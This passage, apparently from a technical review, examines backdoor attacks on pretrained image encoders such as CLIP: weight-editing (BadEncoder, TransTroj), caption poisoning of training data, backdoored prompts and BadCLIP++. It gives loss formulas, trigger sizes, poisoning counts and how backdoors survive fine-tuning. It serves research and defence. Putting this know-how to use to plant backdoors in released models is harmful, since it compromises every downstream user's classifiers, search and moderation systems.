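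The 0.23% is also well below the trigger's 10.38% success rate on a clean encoder, where most of the successes are presumably real trucks. So with the third photograph, the trigger made the classifier mislabel even images of trucks. The trigger still determined the label, but not the label the attacker wanted, so an attack success rate near zero doesn't mean that a model is safe to use.

Using all three photographs gave an attack success rate of 99.24%. The first loss term then averages the similarity over all the reference images, so triggered pictures move towards a point between them in feature space, and in this test that point was on the truck side of the boundary. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as long as the classifier labels at least one reference image correctly. One trial with three pictures is weak evidence for that, since two misclassified photographs could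 also pull the point across the boundary. Still, collecting several pictures takes little effort and clearly improves the attacker's chances.

A more accurate encoder probably also makes the attack more dependable, because a classifier built on it is more likely to assign the attacker's photograph to the class the attacker expects. The STL10 classifier was wrong on about a quarter of its test images, so an attacker who picked a photograph at random had a fair chance of picking one it would misclassify. A classifier built on CLIP is wrong on about 3% of the same test set.

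### What the attacker needs

Jia and colleagues replaced the shadow dataset with 10,000 photographs of food, which have little in common with CIFAR10, to simulate a third party who doesn't have the original training images.

| New classifier for | Shadow images from the encoder's training set | Food photographs |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 photographs | 99.55% | 98.15% |
| Traffic signs | 98.19% | 93.27% |
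| House numbers | 98.30% | 84.80% |

The loss is largest for house numbers, and the baseline of 37.53% inflates the 84.80% figure. The same correction as before shows that the attack captured at least about 76% of the images that the clean classifier would not have assigned to the target. That is still enough to make a digit reader unreliable against anyone who knows the trigger.

One encoder can carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues assigned a white, a green and a purple square to different target classes in the same task, and each had a success rate above 99.7%. When they used each square for a different task, the rates were 100% for house numbers, 100% for STL10 photographs and 93.35% for traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images fell very little in either case. A single backdoored encoder could therefore compromise the classifiers of several unrelated users, if the attacker had anticipated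 each user's task.

The trigger has a minimum size, which varied with the classification task. With the CIFAR10 encoder, a square of 3 by 3 pixels was enough for house numbers, but STL10 photographs needed 5 by 5 and traffic signs 10 by 10. Jia and colleagues call such squares physically realisable, but their experiments add the square digitally in a fixed corner of the picture. The results don't show whether the backdoor would respond to a sticker on a real stop sign, whose size, position and lighting would vary between photographs.

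### Encoders from Google and OpenAI

A network trained on 50,000 tiny images is a poor substitute for the encoders that people download, so Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on two released encoders, CLIP's image encoder and one that Google had trained on ImageNet. Both take larger images, and the white square now covered about 5% of each image.

| New classifier for | Google encoder, clean | Google encoder, altered | CLIP, clean | CLIP, altered |
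|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 5.47% | 98.93% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| STL10 photographs | 10.24% | 99.99% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| House numbers | 32.28% | 99.93% | 20.79% | 99.99% |

The figures are attack success rates for trained classifiers. Jia and colleagues also attacked CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, with similar success. For the Google encoder, the attacker used 1% of the ImageNet training images. For CLIP, the attacker had none of the original training data and used the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images instead. An attacker can therefore alter a large encoder without its original training data and with far less data than was used to train it.

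Accuracy on the three tasks fell by at most 0.4 percentage points with CLIP and rose slightly with Google's encoder. But the loss term that protects accuracy only compares embeddings on the shadow dataset, and CIFAR10 covers only a small part of what CLIP can represent. Tests on three datasets can't rule out that the altered encoder became noticeably worse on other kinds of images, such as satellite images or tissue samples, and a user with such images might have noticed the drop.

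### Replications on newer encoders

Researchers still run tests on the small encoders of 2021. In *BackdoorIDS*, for example, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) test a detector on BadEncoder with an encoder trained on CIFAR10 and a classifier for house numbers. They also found that when the trigger is present, almost none of an altered network's attention goes to the rest of the picture, and hiding parts of the picture hardly changes the embedding until enough of the trigger is hidden. The classifier assigns triggered pictures to the target class with a probability near 100%, whereas its probabilities for ordinary pictures are more evenly spread. This suggests that triggered embeddings usually lie well inside the target region, although probability is only an indirect measure of distance from the boundary.

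Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent replication in *The Platonic Defense*, a paper about a defence. They used seven attacks, including BadEncoder, to plant backdoors in a vision transformer trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and measured the results by linear probing on ImageNet. Without a defence, the average success rate was 99.18%, and the classifiers labelled only 0.60% of triggered images correctly. An average that high across seven attacks means that each attack had a success rate of at least 94%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a trigger with no effect would score only about 0.1%, which avoids the problem of inflated baselines.

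This experiment extends the 2021 results to a much larger network, a different training method and a true linear probe. But it used ImageNet for both the encoder and the classifier, so it is a weaker test of transfer to images that the encoder was not trained on. That transfer is what makes pretrained encoders appealing and Jia and colleagues' traffic-sign results interesting.

BadEncoder did less well in a second set of experiments from an overlapping team. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet18 trained with SimSiam, another image-only method, on 100 ImageNet classes. BadEncoder had a success rate of 84.1%, compared with 99.8% for DRUPE, a variant that also makes the triggered embeddings as a group resemble ordinary ones so that detectors miss them. Clean accuracy was 62.0% with BadEncoder and 59.3% with DRUPE, compared with about 65% for encoders of the same kind backdoored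 through the training data. Altering the weights may have lowered accuracy by a few points here, but the evidence is weak without a figure for an untampered encoder.

The same attack scored 84.1% in one study and over 94% in the other. The reason is unclear because the studies used different networks, training methods and data. One possible cause is the attacker's choice of reference image, which had a large effect with the trucks.

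Attacks through the training data vary far more in success from one set-up to another. SSL-Backdoor, which adds the trigger to some training images of the target class, is one of the seven attacks on DINO, so it must have reached at least 94% there, but it reached only 51.2% on the SimSiam encoder. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, where the attacker altered 1% of CIFAR10, it never exceeded about 39%. CTRL, which hides a faint trigger in the image's frequencies, reached 97.9% on one type of encoder in the same tests but depended heavily on the training method. The results probably vary more because an attacker who poisons data relies on somebody else's training to produce the association he wants, while an attacker with access to the weights can optimise for it directly.

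None of these experiments tests a linear probe trained on a backdoored DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 encoder. *The Platonic Defense* uses DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 only as trusted encoders to compare with the suspect one. Jin and colleagues did attack DINOv2, but in their experiments the user fine-tunes the whole network instead of training only a classifier.

There is little reason to expect newer encoders to resist the attack. The inheritance condition does not depend on how an encoder was trained, and the attack has worked on convolutional networks and transformers, and on encoders trained with and without captions. The larger uncertainty comes from how people use the newer encoders. BadEncoder changes one embedding for the whole image, which is what a classifier uses. A system that outlines objects or estimates depth usually uses a separate embedding for each patch, and an attack that controls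 the overall embedding may leave many patch embeddings far from what the attacker wants.

### Tasks the attacker did not choose

In all of Jia and colleagues' successful attacks, the attacker knew what the user would build and chose a reference image to suit it. But many people download a popular encoder for purposes that no attacker has thought of.

Suppose somebody trains a classifier for 101 kinds of food on an encoder whose backdoor gives triggered pictures the embedding of a priority-road sign. The trigger is a white square in the corner. The classifier has no class for road signs, so a picture of soup with the trigger is labeled as whichever dish scores highest for that embedding, perhaps waffles. Other triggered pictures get nearly the same embedding, so most of them will also be labeled waffles. The attacker can't choose the dish and may never learn which it is. Because the classifier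 wasn't trained to place road signs in any class, the embedding could also lie near a boundary between several dishes, and the triggered pictures would then be divided among them.

Jia and colleagues did not measure this. For tasks outside the attack, they report accuracy only on clean images, and when they planted three triggers for three tasks, they tested each trigger only on its own task. The misclassified trucks are the closest evidence, because there too the classifier gave the reference image a label the attacker had not intended, and most triggered images did not get the label the attacker wanted.

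*Backdoor Complications* (2026) measures the effect directly, but in language models. The researchers planted backdoors in three widely used pretrained models and fine-tuned them on 15 datasets for tasks unrelated to the attack. Inputs with the trigger tended to collapse into arbitrary classes, and this was common whether the attacker had targeted one task or several. Fine-tuned text models differ from a frozen image encoder, but if anything, one would expect the collapse to be more complete with a frozen encoder, because the shared embedding does not change after the download.

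These side effects can help the attacker or expose him. He can make a classifier fail without knowing what it is for, as long as he can get the trigger into its inputs. But users in unrelated fields may come across the trigger by accident, especially if it is as plain as a white square, which could turn up as a label or a blank corner in a scanned picture. If their classifier labels every such picture as waffles, they may start to question the encoder. *Backdoor Complications* also describes a modified attack that trains on additional, unrelated datasets to suppress the side effects. The attack kept a nearly perfect success rate on the intended task, and models behaved normally on unrelated tasks that were not used in its training. If this modification also works for image encoders, a user who tests a suspicious pattern on her own task and sees nothing odd will learn very little about the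 pattern's effect on other tasks.

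## Experiments with zero-shot classifiers

With a newly trained classifier, BadEncoder failed for two of three truck photographs because the classifier put them in the wrong class. Zero-shot use removes most of this uncertainty because the user trains nothing and the text encoder is released with the image encoder. The attacker can build the user's classifier before publishing anything and check that it labels his reference image correctly. He has to guess only the class names and the wording of the sentences, and CLIP has a standard set of 80 sentence templates, which produce text such as "a photo of a basketball" and "a toy basketball".

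### Captions that name the target class

The first experiments assumed a weaker attacker, who cannot change the weights. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis asked how many misleading image-caption pairs such an attacker would need to add to the training data of a model like CLIP. To link a patch to basketballs, for example, the attacker pastes it onto pictures of many different things and pairs each picture with a caption about basketball. Training with the contrastive loss then moves the embedding of each patched picture closer to that of its caption. The pictures share little except the patch, and the captions share little except the word "basketball", so the model learns to connect the two.

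The attacker can find captions by searching the training set for the name of the target class. Some fit badly, such as one about a hoop on the side of a house, but most are good enough. The captions need to vary because the loss can bring an image and its caption together by moving either embedding, and if training moved only the caption's embedding, the image encoder would not learn the backdoor. With many different captions, changing how the model embeds the patch is easier than changing how it embeds every caption.

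Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, three million captioned images from the web. The patch that triggered their backdoor covered about 0.5% of each picture. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The target was one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the success rate by chance would be close to zero. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on clean images. Making the model misclassify one particular picture was much easier, and three poisoned pairs were enough in 40% of trials.

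The 50% is an average over many training runs. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each poisoning rate, and three rates took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. For their other experiments they replaced the success rate with a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score. With $u$ and $v$ for two random images, $e$ for the trigger, $f$ for the encoder and $s$ for the similarity of two embeddings, it is

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\, s\big(f(u \oplus e), f(v \oplus e)\big) - \operatorname{mean}\, s\big(f(u), f(v)\big)}{\sigma}$$

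where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarity between clean images. (The formula in the paper divides by the variance, but the text describes the results in standard deviations.) In a model with 0.01% of its data poisoned, two triggered images had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images, which gives a z-score of about 5.

A high z-score means that triggered images get similar embeddings. Carlini and Terzis found that the more similar two embeddings are, the more likely the two images are to have the same label, and they use the z-score as a stand-in for the success rate. But the label that triggered images share may not be the one the attacker chose. Jia and colleagues' third truck photograph had a success rate of only 0.23%, but it would probably have had a high z-score.

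With that reservation, the z-scores suggest that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the data. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or three million. With 75, it was weaker on datasets of more than a million pairs. Larger models were also easier to attack. A model with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with five million had z-scores from 0.3 to 5.4, and one with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. When the attacker could poison only a few pictures, the backdoor was stronger if the patch was in the same corner each time. With more than about 300 poisoned pictures, random positions gave a stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image.

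Carlini and Terzis also trained linear probes on the poisoned encoders. Sometimes the backdoor worked in the zero-shot classifier but not in the linear probe, which they did not explain. One possible reason is that the misleading captions pull triggered pictures towards the embeddings of sentences, which a zero-shot classifier compares pictures with. A linear probe instead learns its boundaries from the embeddings of real photographs, and the poisoned data does not directly pull triggered pictures towards real photographs of the target class.

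### Replications of the caption attack

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions. With 150 poisoned pairs, the backdoor succeeded on 78% of 300 test images. The 2021 attack reached 50% with half as many poisoned pairs, but the 78% comes from a single training run on a smaller dataset. In runs with 100,000 pairs, 90 of them poisoned, the success rate was only about 40%, although the poisoned share was six times as large. This is consistent with the number of poisoned pairs mattering more than their share of the dataset, though the training settings also differed.

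Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary training choices can defeat the attack. When they randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the images during training and made small changes to the captions, the success rate in the smaller runs fell from 42.3% to 0.33%, with no other defence. Many developers make such alterations to improve accuracy, so an honest provider could block the backdoor without knowing about it, and the attacker cannot find out in advance whether this will happen.

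### BadEncoder on CLIP

An attacker who edits the weights gets far more consistent results. Jia and colleagues altered CLIP's image encoder with the method they had used on trained classifiers, left the text encoder unchanged, and tested the pair on three zero-shot tasks.

| Zero-shot task | Target class | Success rate, clean CLIP | Success rate, altered CLIP | Accuracy, clean CLIP | Accuracy, altered CLIP |
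|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Stop sign | 1.96% | 99.82% | 29.83% | 29.84% |
| STL10 photographs | Truck | 10.08% | 99.96% | 94.60% | 92.80% |
| House numbers | Digit zero | 53.55% | 100.00% | 11.73% | 11.16% |

The house numbers are a weak test because CLIP's accuracy on the ten digits was only 11.73%, hardly better than guessing, and the untampered model already classified more than half of the triggered pictures as zero. The altered encoder led to all of them being classified as zero, so the backdoor was present, but nobody would rely on such an inaccurate digit classifier. The traffic-sign result is much clearer because the trigger had almost no effect without the backdoor, although the clean classifier still recognised fewer than a third of the signs.

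Only the STL10 classifier is good enough to use, and it is also the one whose accuracy fell noticeably, by 1.8 percentage points. A trained classifier on the same altered CLIP design lost 0.4 points. The zero-shot loss is probably larger because the text embeddings stay fixed, so the classifier can't adjust if tampering slightly shifts the embeddings of ordinary pictures, as a newly trained classifier can.

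### Editing the weights compared with poisoning the data

| | Editing the weights | Poisoning the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A clean encoder, and a way to get users to download the altered one | A place to put images and captions where dataset builders will collect them |
| Material | 50,000 unlabelled pictures and a reference image, in the tests on CLIP | 150 to 300 misleading pairs among one to three million |
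| Zero-shot success rate | 99.8% to 100% | 50% to 78% |
| Testing | The attacker can test the encoder before release | The attacker has to wait until the provider publishes |
| People exposed | Users of the altered copy | Everyone who uses the provider's release |

The success rates are not directly comparable because Jia and colleagues used a patch about ten times as large relative to the picture, and classifiers with 10 or 43 classes instead of 1,000. But an attacker with the weights has more control than one who poisons data, who gets only one attempt. With the weights, an attacker can measure the loss of accuracy and choose a different reference image if the first one fails.

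Editing an encoder can take more pictures than the published success rates suggest. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested BadEncoder on CLIP with different numbers of pictures available to the attacker, using a classifier trained on 16 labelled pictures per class from STL10. The attack's success rate was 99.96% with 50,000 extra unlabelled STL10 pictures, 92.47% with 5,000 and 17.39% with 1,000. With 5,000 pictures of house numbers instead, it was 11.45%, about what the trigger achieves on a clean encoder. Jia and colleagues had much better results with 10,000 food photographs, but on a small encoder. Collecting 50,000 unlabelled photographs is not very hard, and Bai and colleagues had a reason to stress this weakness, since their own attack needs no extra pictures.

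Poisoning costs the attacker almost nothing unless he wants to test the attack first by training a model himself. Carlini and Terzis estimate that one training run takes about 100 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and 600 on a set of 15 million pairs. A run on a dataset the size of CLIP's takes far more. The attacker also has to get his pairs into the dataset. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) cites earlier researchers who gained control of part of a dataset such as LAION-400M at low cost. It is uncertain how many pairs he would need in a dataset that large. He might need 40,000 if the share of poisoned pairs matters (0.01% of CLIP's 400 million), or a few hundred if only the count does. Carlini and Terzis tested the second possibility only on datasets of up to three million pairs.

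To save computation, *Perturb and Recover* continues training an already trained CLIP model on poisoned pairs. Bai and colleagues quote a success rate of 94.60% for a backdoor planted this way, in a set-up from the work on CleanCLIP, a repair method. Such rates are weaker evidence about an attacker who posts pictures on the web, because the attacker's pairs would be a tiny part of the original training data.

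### Backdoors in a learned prompt

Prompt learning, which trains only the vectors that replace the wording of the class sentences, falls between the zero-shot case and a newly trained classifier. Bai and colleagues consider a customer who sends a few labelled pictures to a dishonest prompt-learning service and gets back a prompt with a backdoor. (Another attack called BadCLIP, by Liang and colleagues, poisons CLIP's training data instead.)

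In Bai and colleagues' attack, a small network generates a prompt for each image from its embedding. The attacker trains this network together with a faint trigger that covers the whole image, using two loss terms that reward the correct label for clean images and the target class for triggered ones. The trigger changes the image's embedding and, through the network, the class sentences. In the inheritance condition, this changes both $t$ and $w$, so the triggered image's embedding doesn't have to move as far.

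Across 11 datasets, the attack had an average success rate of 99.52% on the classes the attacker had trained on and 99.02% on other classes from the same datasets. With a fixed prompt, which the trigger cannot influence, the success rate was 95.31% on the training classes but only 2.21% on the others, so the backdoor carries over to new classes because the prompt responds to the image. Average clean accuracy was one to two points below that of CoCoOp, a comparable method without a backdoor. On unfamiliar breeds in a dataset of pets, however, clean accuracy fell from 97.69% to 84.03%, which a careful customer might notice.

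Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, tested whether such a prompt still works with a different encoder. They used four medical encoders related to CLIP: MedCLIP for chest X-rays, PLIP and QuiltNet for tissue images, and BioMedCLIP for a wider range of medical images. The attacker learns a prompt and a faint noise pattern from 32 images per class, and also adds a small fixed patch to the image. On the encoder used to learn the prompt and noise, the attack's success rate was above 95% in 10 of 12 combinations of encoder and dataset, and the lowest rate was 82.0%. These rates exclude images that really show the target class.

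To measure transfer, Khan and colleagues subtract the success rate of a transferred attack from that of an attack made for the receiving encoder, so a value near zero means the attack lost little strength. From MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP the loss was below 0.1, and the transferred attack still succeeded roughly 90% of the time or more. From BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP, the attack lost much of its strength. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, direction mattered less than the dataset. Transfer was weakest on Kather, a set of bowel-cancer tissue images, and strongest on DigestPath, a set of digestive-system tissue images, where the attack lost almost no strength. But on DigestPath the transferred prompt also made the classifier considerably less accurate on clean images, so a hospital that tested the classifier would have had good reason to reject it.

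BioMedCLIP may be vulnerable to patch triggers in general. When the attacker poisoned the prompt training with a patch without learned noise, the success rate was between 94.2% and 100% on BioMedCLIP but between 28.4% and 51.0% on MedCLIP. The transferred attack also includes a patch, which could account for some of the asymmetry.

Khan and colleagues also give no untampered baseline. They treat the success rate as undefined for a clean prompt, although one could measure how often the trigger produces the target class with it. Their repair method offers a rough substitute. It trains a new prompt on clean pictures only and pushes it away from the infected one. With the new prompt, the trigger still sent between 5.1% and 66.6% of images to the target class, depending on the encoder and dataset. Neither the encoder nor the clean pictures contain a planted response to the trigger, so much of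 the remaining effect probably comes from ordinary mistakes and from noise that would also disturb an untampered model, as an adversarial perturbation does.

This kind of transfer differs from inheritance through an encoder, in which the backdoor passes to every system built on the encoder and rewriting the class sentences does not remove it. Here the encoder is clean, and the attacker has compromised the prompt, a small file used with it. A user who deletes the prompt and writes her own class sentences gets back an untampered CLIP, although the noise may still mislead it somewhat. Other users of the encoder are unaffected unless they download the prompt. The transfer results show that choosing a different encoder does not reliably protect those who do.

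### Search, filtering and moderation

Many systems use CLIP's similarity scores without sorting pictures into classes. A search engine ranks a collection by similarity to a query, and a filter keeps or rejects a picture depending on whether its score passes a threshold.

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested image search with the trigger in the query instead of the picture. They paired photographs of boats with captions about other things, added the trigger sentence "Please return high-quality results." to each caption, and trained CLIP models on a million pairs that included these. When a query ended with that sentence, a boat came first in 98.68% of cases, whatever the rest of the query described, compared with 0.38% for a model trained on clean data. On a noisier dataset, a boat came first in 79.10% of cases. An ordinary user might well type such a sentence. But the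 experiment only tested a trigger in text, so it doesn't show whether a patch on a picture would move that picture to the top of the results.

Bai and colleagues tried the reverse, using pictures to retrieve captions. Recall at the first position was 98.3% for triggered pictures and 85.2% for clean ones. They tested their compromised prompt on one benchmark, Flickr30K, so the experiment also does not closely resemble a search service built on a backdoored encoder.

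The classification results are a poor guide to how these attacks would work in search and moderation. In a zero-shot classifier with ten classes, a triggered picture has to match the target sentence better than it matches nine others, but in a search it has to match the query better than every other picture in the collection does, including real examples of what the user asked for. BadEncoder might manage this fairly often, because it gives triggered pictures nearly the same embedding as a genuine example of the target class, but genuine examples also vary in how well they match a sentence. In moderation, the attacker would need a forbidden picture to score as harmless and the trigger to survive any resizing and compression the platform applies. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Carlini and Terzis tested that.

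The builders of LAION-400M were already filtering their data with CLIP in 2021, the year Carlini and Terzis wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody yet used models like it in security-critical situations. A backdoored encoder used this way might give a high score to a triggered picture with a false caption, letting poisoned pairs into the training data for the next generation of models. Attack success rates don't show whether such a pair would pass the filter, because that would depend on the size of the score, and the rates record only which class scored highest.

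## Experiments in which the user fine-tunes the encoder

Fine-tuning changes the embeddings that the attacker set up before release. Its reported effect on the backdoor ranges from complete erasure to no measurable loss. The backdoors in these experiments already work when the attacker releases the encoder, unlike the one in *Poison-then-Hide*, which stays inactive until the user trains.

### Latent Backdoor and its frozen layers

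Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed an early attack of this kind in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker builds a backdoored "teacher" classifier on a pretrained model, which requires labelled pictures similar to the ones the victim will use. The victim later fine-tunes the teacher into her own "student" classifier, which inherits the backdoor.

The attack relies on the user freezing some layers, a common way to save computation. The attacker puts the backdoor in those layers, so fine-tuning does not change their output for a triggered image. The inheritance condition then applies with the frozen layers as the encoder and all later layers as the classifier.

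When the user trains every layer, this protection disappears. Jin and colleagues report that the attack's success rate falls from 99% to 0%. They also ran Latent Backdoor themselves with full fine-tuning. On a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs, the success rate was 5.43% and the flip rate was 0.14%, so the trigger changed almost no predictions. On CLIP, with another aerial dataset of 45 classes, the success rate was about 2% both before and after fine-tuning, which is roughly chance. The CLIP result is hard to interpret because the attack may not have worked even before fine-tuning.

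### NeuBA and its fixed outputs

NeuBA, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, ties each trigger to a made-up embedding instead of a reference image. After fine-tuning, each of these embeddings falls into one of the user's classes. A few triggers are usually enough to reach both classes in a two-class task, but when there are a hundred classes, the attacker's target class may have no trigger.

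Jin and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removed NeuBA's effect. They tested the attack in its original, untargeted form, in which any triggered picture that the model gets wrong counts as a success. On tissue images, the model got 15.66% of triggered pictures wrong, compared with 15.61% of ordinary pictures (a clean accuracy of 84.39%). On aerial photographs, the two error rates were 12.71% and 12.30%.

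Wang and colleagues got very different results when they adapted NeuBA to tasks with many classes. After full fine-tuning of a vision transformer, the attack's success rate was between 56.30% and 81.95% on six tasks, but on a ResNet-18 it never exceeded 14%. The accuracy of their clean models casts some doubt on these numbers. An untampered ResNet-18 fine-tuned on photographs of pets reached 88.09% accuracy in their other experiments but only 60.43% in the NeuBA experiments. The network and the pictures should have been the same in both, so the NeuBA runs must have used a different training procedure. If that procedure changed the encoder less, it would have preserved more of the backdoor.

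### TransTroj

In their own attack, TransTroj, Wang and colleagues avoid hand-made triggers because they expect fine-tuning to erase them. The attacker downloads ten pictures of the target class and averages their embeddings to get a reference $r$. Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $s$ the cosine similarity, and $x$ a picture from a collection of 50,000 unlabelled photographs. The attacker first looks for a faint pattern $\delta$, which may change each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, that maximises

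$$\operatorname{mean}_x\; s\big(f(x + \delta),\, r\big)$$

No weights have changed yet. The result is a pattern that makes an untampered encoder place pictures of all kinds nearer to, say, sunflowers. The attacker then keeps $\delta$ fixed and trains an altered encoder $f'$ to maximise

$$\operatorname{mean}_x\Big[\, s\big(f'(x + \delta),\, r\big) + \lambda\, s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term moves the embeddings of triggered pictures the rest of the way to $r$, and the second keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures where they were. TransTroj doesn't need the extra term that BadEncoder used to keep its reference embedding from moving, because $r$ comes from the clean encoder and stays constant.

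Wang and colleagues simulated the user by adding a linear classifier to encoders trained on ImageNet, then training the whole network for 20 passes over a labelled dataset. They did this for each of six datasets, including Caltech 101 and Caltech 256, which contain pictures of everyday objects, and a set of pictures of 37 cat and dog breeds. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning and the number of pictures the user trained on.

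| User's task | Training pictures | BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | BadEncoder, transformer | TransTroj, ResNet-18 | TransTroj, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9.81% | 0.09% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.12% | 0.41% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs | 39,200 | 5.75% | 0.25% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Caltech 256 | about 23,800 | 26.87% | 0.07% | 98.79% | 99.80% |
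| Caltech 101 | about 6,900 | 1.04% | 0.06% | 98.68% | 99.36% |
| Pet breeds | 3,680 | 81.28% | 0.11% | 99.73% | 100.0% |

TransTroj did somewhat worse on VGG-11, an older convolutional network, where its lowest success rate was 91.47%. Most downstream models were within one percentage point of the accuracy achieved with a clean encoder. The largest losses were in classifying pet breeds, where accuracy fell from 92.75% to 89.26% with the transformer and by a similar amount with VGG-11.

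BadEncoder's 9.81% on ResNet-18 is about what a trigger with no effect would score, because one in ten CIFAR-10 test pictures shows the target class. Fine-tuning had therefore erased that backdoor. The transformer's 0.09% is well below that level, so its trigger still had an effect, perhaps making the model assign pictures to a wrong class other than the target, as with Jia and colleagues' misclassified trucks.

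BadEncoder also remained most effective after fine-tuning on the smallest dataset, which had 3,680 pictures of pets. There, 81.28% of triggered pictures were still classified as the target class, perhaps because 20 passes over so few pictures involve far fewer updates than 20 passes over 50,000. But ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so the pet pictures were also among those most like the encoder's original training data, and fine-tuning may have changed the encoder's features for them less. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither fits the Caltech 101 result well.

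The number of fine-tuning passes also affects the backdoor's success rate. On Caltech 101, TransTroj's success rate fell only from 99.71% after the first pass to 98.68% after the twentieth. In one NeuBA run on Caltech 256, it fell from 97.33% after two passes to 46.32% after twelve, so researchers who stopped after two passes would have reported that NeuBA survives fine-tuning.

One altered ResNet-18 could also carry five backdoors for five different tasks, with success rates between 98.21% and 99.98%. In another test, a single sunflower backdoor worked on all three datasets that contain sunflowers. An attacker therefore needs to anticipate only a class that the user will include, not the exact dataset. CLIP was just as vulnerable, with a backdoor success rate of 100% on three tasks when the encoder was frozen and 98.85% to 100% after full fine-tuning.

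### How much of TransTroj is a backdoor

The optimised trigger accounts for much of TransTroj's durability. Wang and colleagues replaced it with other triggers and kept everything else the same, with sunflower as the target class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
| Regular stripes | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
| Random noise | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |
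| Optimised pattern | 100.0% | 98.68% | 98.79% |

The hand-made triggers gave inconsistent results. The patch survived best on the dataset with the most training images, so the amount of clean data explains at most part of the variation.

The optimised pattern already pushes pictures towards sunflowers on an untampered encoder, as an adversarial perturbation would, and it might still do so after that encoder is fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues don't report this untampered baseline. They report that the attack becomes much weaker when the pattern may change each pixel by at most 3 instead of 10, because the trigger then no longer brings embeddings close to the target before the weights change. Altering the weights is therefore not enough by itself. It is unknown how much the altered weights add to the perturbation's effect after fine-tuning, and some of the figures near 100% may partly measure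 a weakness that every copy of the encoder has.

The victim's classifier fails either way, but the distinction matters when choosing a precaution. If the perturbation caused most of the failures, downloading the encoder from its original publisher would not remove the danger.

### BadCLIP and BadCLIP++

BadCLIP, the attack by Liang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to CLIP's training data. (Bai and colleagues' attack of the same name works through prompts.) The attacker designs a patch that, even before the poisoned training, gives pictures embeddings close to those of both photographs and descriptions of the target class, here bananas. The attacker then pairs patched pictures with varied captions about bananas and continues CLIP's training on a dataset that includes these pairs. Because the patch already brings the embeddings close to the target, this training changes the weights less,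 and later fine-tuning on clean data has less to undo.

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) make the attack harder to notice and harder to erase. The trigger looks like a small QR code, covers about 0.5% of the picture and appears at random positions. The attacker inserts a phrase about bananas into a caption instead of replacing it, and selects captions that remain close in meaning to the target. This disguise weakens the attack, and the mixed captions alone cut the original BadCLIP's success rate from 98.81% to 63.22%.

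Two loss terms for designing the trigger recover most of that. One draws the embeddings of triggered pictures into a tight cluster, and the other moves the cluster's centre towards the average embedding of real banana pictures. An attacker who also controls the training can add two more terms. One keeps the embeddings of triggered pictures close to those of their captions, and the other keeps the weights that matter most for ordinary recognition near their original values.

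Liang and colleagues continued to train a finished CLIP model on 500,000 pairs, of which they had poisoned 1,500 (0.3%). The attack then had a success rate of 99.99% in zero-shot classification on ImageNet. Accuracy was 58.92%, against 59.69% for the clean model. Like other results from continued training, this is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by posting pictures on the web. The attacker must also control the training to reach 99.99%, since the success rate was 98.92% without the two extra terms.

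Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs from the same web collection. Afterward, BadCLIP still succeeded 92.50% of the time and BadCLIP++ 99.99%. The version of BadCLIP++ that only poisons data fell to 93.41%, hardly better than BadCLIP, so most of the added durability depends on controlling the training. The success rates of simpler attacks fell further in the same test, from 97.00% to 64.52% for a plain patch, from 98.37% to 32.45% for a warping of the whole picture, and from 88.97% to 53.21% for BadEncoder.

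A backdoor can fail when the user discards the text encoder and trains her own classifier. Carlini and Terzis saw backdoors that worked in a zero-shot classifier but failed in a linear probe. When Liang and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained a new linear classifier for ImageNet, the attack success rate was 87.43% for BadCLIP++, 76.00% for BadCLIP, and 0.19% for the plain patch. Replacing the classifier weakened most of these attacks far more than fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs did. Liang and colleagues did not test the two changes together, although someone who fine-tunes CLIP to classify her own images normally makes both.

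They also printed the triggers as stickers, put them on fruit, packaging and household objects, and photographed the objects with phones. BadCLIP++ succeeded in 65.03% of cases and the plain patch in 17.86%. BadCLIP and BadEncoder never succeeded. A backdoor that survives fine-tuning may therefore still fail when its trigger is printed and photographed.

### What the BadCLIP++ theorem proves

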